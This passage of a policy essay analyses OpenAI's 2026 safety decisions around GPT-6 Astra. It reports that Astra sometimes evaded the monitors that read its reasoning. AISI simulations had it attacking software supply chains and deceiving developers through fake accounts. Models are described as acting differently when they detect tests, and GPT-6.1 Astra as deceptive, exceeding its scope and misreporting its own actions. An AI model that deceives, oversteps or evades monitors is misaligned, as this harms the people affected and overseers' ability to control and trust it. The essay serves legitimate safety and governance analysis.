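OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof for its most serious alerts to the people who want to continue, unlike in the Challenger teleconference. Its system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible even if most alarms are false. If one alarm in 20 is real and a pause costs $50,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever a real breach would do more than $1 million of damage.

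Paging three teams could leave each waiting for the others to act, but software has since taken over part of the job. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, described the safeguards OpenAI published in November. The company trains models without internet access, and if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, though somebody still has to decide when to restart it. When somebody orders a research workload to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. xAI, by contrast, took at least three hours to disable Grok after noticing its offensive posts. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool introduced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

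Sam Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A few days earlier Anthropic, its main rival, had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI accepted the delay while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

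The pause is fairly good evidence that senior leaders will sometimes give up speed for safety. It would be stronger evidence if they had acted before the breach. Afterwards, they were also protecting the company's reputation and its relations with governments, and a chief executive who cared only about those might have ordered a similar pause.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's condition for release.

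OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI attributes its conclusions only to "we". It does not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, name the person who approved the release, or say whether anyone in the group had reservations. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of that recommendation, so they may know more than the public about how close the decision was.

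OpenAI's published reasoning was more detailed. In one test modelled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

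By then, OpenAI had also added requirements for internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a new Astra model must pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff can use it widely as a coding agent. After the Hugging Face breach, these requirements may matter as much as those for public release.

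### What the British testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI gave the model cybersecurity evaluations and watched whether it attacked targets it had no permission to attack. Another AI system simulated the surroundings, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would try by itself.

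Astra attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of the simulations by tampering with code that other programs rely on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found this kind of behavior more often in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

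OpenAI had found Astra better behaved than Sol, and AISI found it worse. Both findings can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI's figures of 56% and zero came from versions of a single benchmark. If OpenAI had run 100 tests and seen no attacks, the true rate on that benchmark could still have been as high as about 3%. A clean record on one benchmark is even weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a simulated open-source project. On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

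Customers should expect a rate lower than 29.2%, since they use Astra with its filters on. If the filters stopped 95% of such attempts, attacks would get through in about 1.5% of runs like AISI's. The model also often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which might have made it less careful. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked "targets it stated were real".

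The result is directly relevant to the condition that OpenAI set in 2023 and later dropped. Nobody had told Astra to attack those targets. Some of the simulated attacks may have fallen short of Critical-level tasks, but the result would have been hard to describe as dependable evidence that the model would not start such a task unprompted.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. If OpenAI's leaders had the findings before the release, they went ahead despite them, presumably because they trusted the filters. If OpenAI received the findings later, they came too late to affect the decision.

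### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation a few hours earlier. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting honestly what it had done.

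Jain described the decision as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An agent is of little use if it asks permission at every obstacle, but if it never asks, it may delete somebody's files to finish a job. Product staff might reasonably have wanted a different balance, so the decision was partly a judgment about how much risk the extra persistence was worth.

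The public knows the reasons and that the head of safety systems presented them. OpenAI does not appear to have said who first raised the concern, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether Altman made the final decision, or whether the board took part. The model may simply have failed a required test, so that nobody senior had to intervene. Jain's team may have persuaded reluctant executives, or the executives may have been more cautious than the team. Each possibility would support a different view of who should make such decisions, so the case is weaker evidence for either local decisions or escalation than it first appears.

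The September 2026 case is better evidence for the value of measuring the right thing. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, testers had only their impressions to weigh against good usage figures. In September 2026, the people with doubts had test results on deception, which a manager responsible for safety could defend publicly.

If "the bar" only requires a new model to behave no worse than the last one, it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparisons between GPT-4o updates. AISI had just reported a serious fault in GPT-6 Astra.

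The cancellation was costly. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a stunt to make the model sound powerful, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the company may recover much of what it spent on training.

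### Three dismissed researchers

Eleven days later, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

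The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had complained about the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and which rules covered it. OpenAI needs to protect secrets, especially after finding that one of its models could break into well-protected systems. A careless message about an unpatched weakness could do serious harm, and a company that never punished such carelessness would be hard to trust with a dangerous model. But an outside evaluator is useful only if staff can tell it things the company would rather keep quiet, and a broad rule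 on sensitive information can cover almost anything useful they could tell it.

The dismissals could have a large effect on other staff even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that contact with evaluators is risky. As an invented example, suppose three people know about a fault in a model, and each has an independent 60% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If the dismissals halve each person's chance of reporting to 30%, the chance that nobody does rises to 0.7³, or about 34%. Nobody has published a measurement of how reporting at OpenAI actually changed.

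OpenAI can reduce this risk by making clear in advance how much researchers may say to METR. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation through the company's internal reporting policy, but that doesn't cover what a researcher may tell METR. California's whistleblower law protects certain reports to officials and inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator.

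In November OpenAI set out rules for METR and the three other organisations that now assess its models from inside. The rules cover discussions with employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. A researcher who talks to METR under those rules should be safer than one who relies on their own understanding of the job. How well the rules work will depend on whether staff use them to pass on unwelcome findings.

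### Doubts among staff

On 24 November Axios reported that rank-and-file researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with executives about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarised the report, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Some staff feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting competition ahead of safety. Some experts thought companies should pause training, while others were confident that people could stay in control even if the models became much more capable.

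The worries centred on the companies' unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public versions. Several people described models that can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had made the same point publicly in September. If they are right, the test results that reach a review board may make a model look better than it is, and a researcher who has watched it work for weeks may know something the scores don't show. Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot would then apply to a researcher who wants to stop.

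Axios reported that many of the people closest to the models at these two companies were more cautious than their superiors. In the earlier model's terms, the superior's bias *s* may be larger than the team's bias *t*, at least for some teams. If so, moving a decision up to the superior would make a wrongful release more likely.

However, about twenty interviews can't show how common this view is. The two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Safety researchers may also be more cautious than product teams, so "staff" may not be the right group to compare with "executives".

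The companies' leaders have answered such criticism in public. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Dario Amodei said that rapid development and safety need not conflict. He said the company would not speed up training and release until it was confident of safety and human control, and would not give in to pressure from business or politicians. Six days after the Axios report, he announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models. Altman and Amodei both justify heavy investment by pointing to possible medical breakthroughs and a higher standard of living. They also argue that China could overtake American companies if the United States held back.

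These replies don't fully answer the researchers' complaint. Most of the benefits would still arrive if a model came out some months later, and the argument about China is about how fast the whole country should move, not whether a particular model is under control. Amodei's promise addresses the complaint, but it leaves him and his colleagues to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Whether a company should decide at all

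Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. A company earns more when it has the best model on the market, and even if OpenAI behaves well, competitors may use the delay to get ahead. Jackson also argued that OpenAI had not earned blind trust. Kobie reported that OpenAI's agents had breached several outside organisations, including an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and Jackson criticised the company for seemingly taking weeks to tell Australian officials.

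The argument about incentives is strong, because changing who holds authority within a company doesn't make the company bear more of the harm to outsiders. A government reviewer is at least supposed to consider all the harm. There was no such reviewer, so the White House learned of the Astra delay because OpenAI chose to tell it.

One reader objected to Jackson that only OpenAI can decide not to release what it has made. That is true of any product, and OpenAI could still hold back a model that the government had approved. Government approval would add a second reviewer, which is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. AISI's tests revealed behaviour that OpenAI's published tests had not, and a regulator that only read OpenAI's system card would have added much less.

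Government review would also have problems. A regulator would need access to unreleased models and people who can test them, and the best testers often work for the companies or depend on them for access. Reviews would also wrongly delay some releases, which in cybersecurity can leave defenders without a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. A regulator also might not be more cautious than the company. President Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, so an agency that answered to him might have pressed for an earlier release.

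These are good reasons to limit government approval to the few models that reach something like the Critical level, and to give the decision to a body with some protection from politicians. Routine updates are too frequent and mostly too harmless to justify government approval. By August, American lawmakers had begun to propose measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act mentioned in an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The European Commission can already restrict a model in the EU, though companies don't need its approval before a launch.

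Approval before release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. To prevent a similar breach, a regulator would need the right to inspect how a company trains and tests its models, and to stop that work if the safeguards were inadequate.
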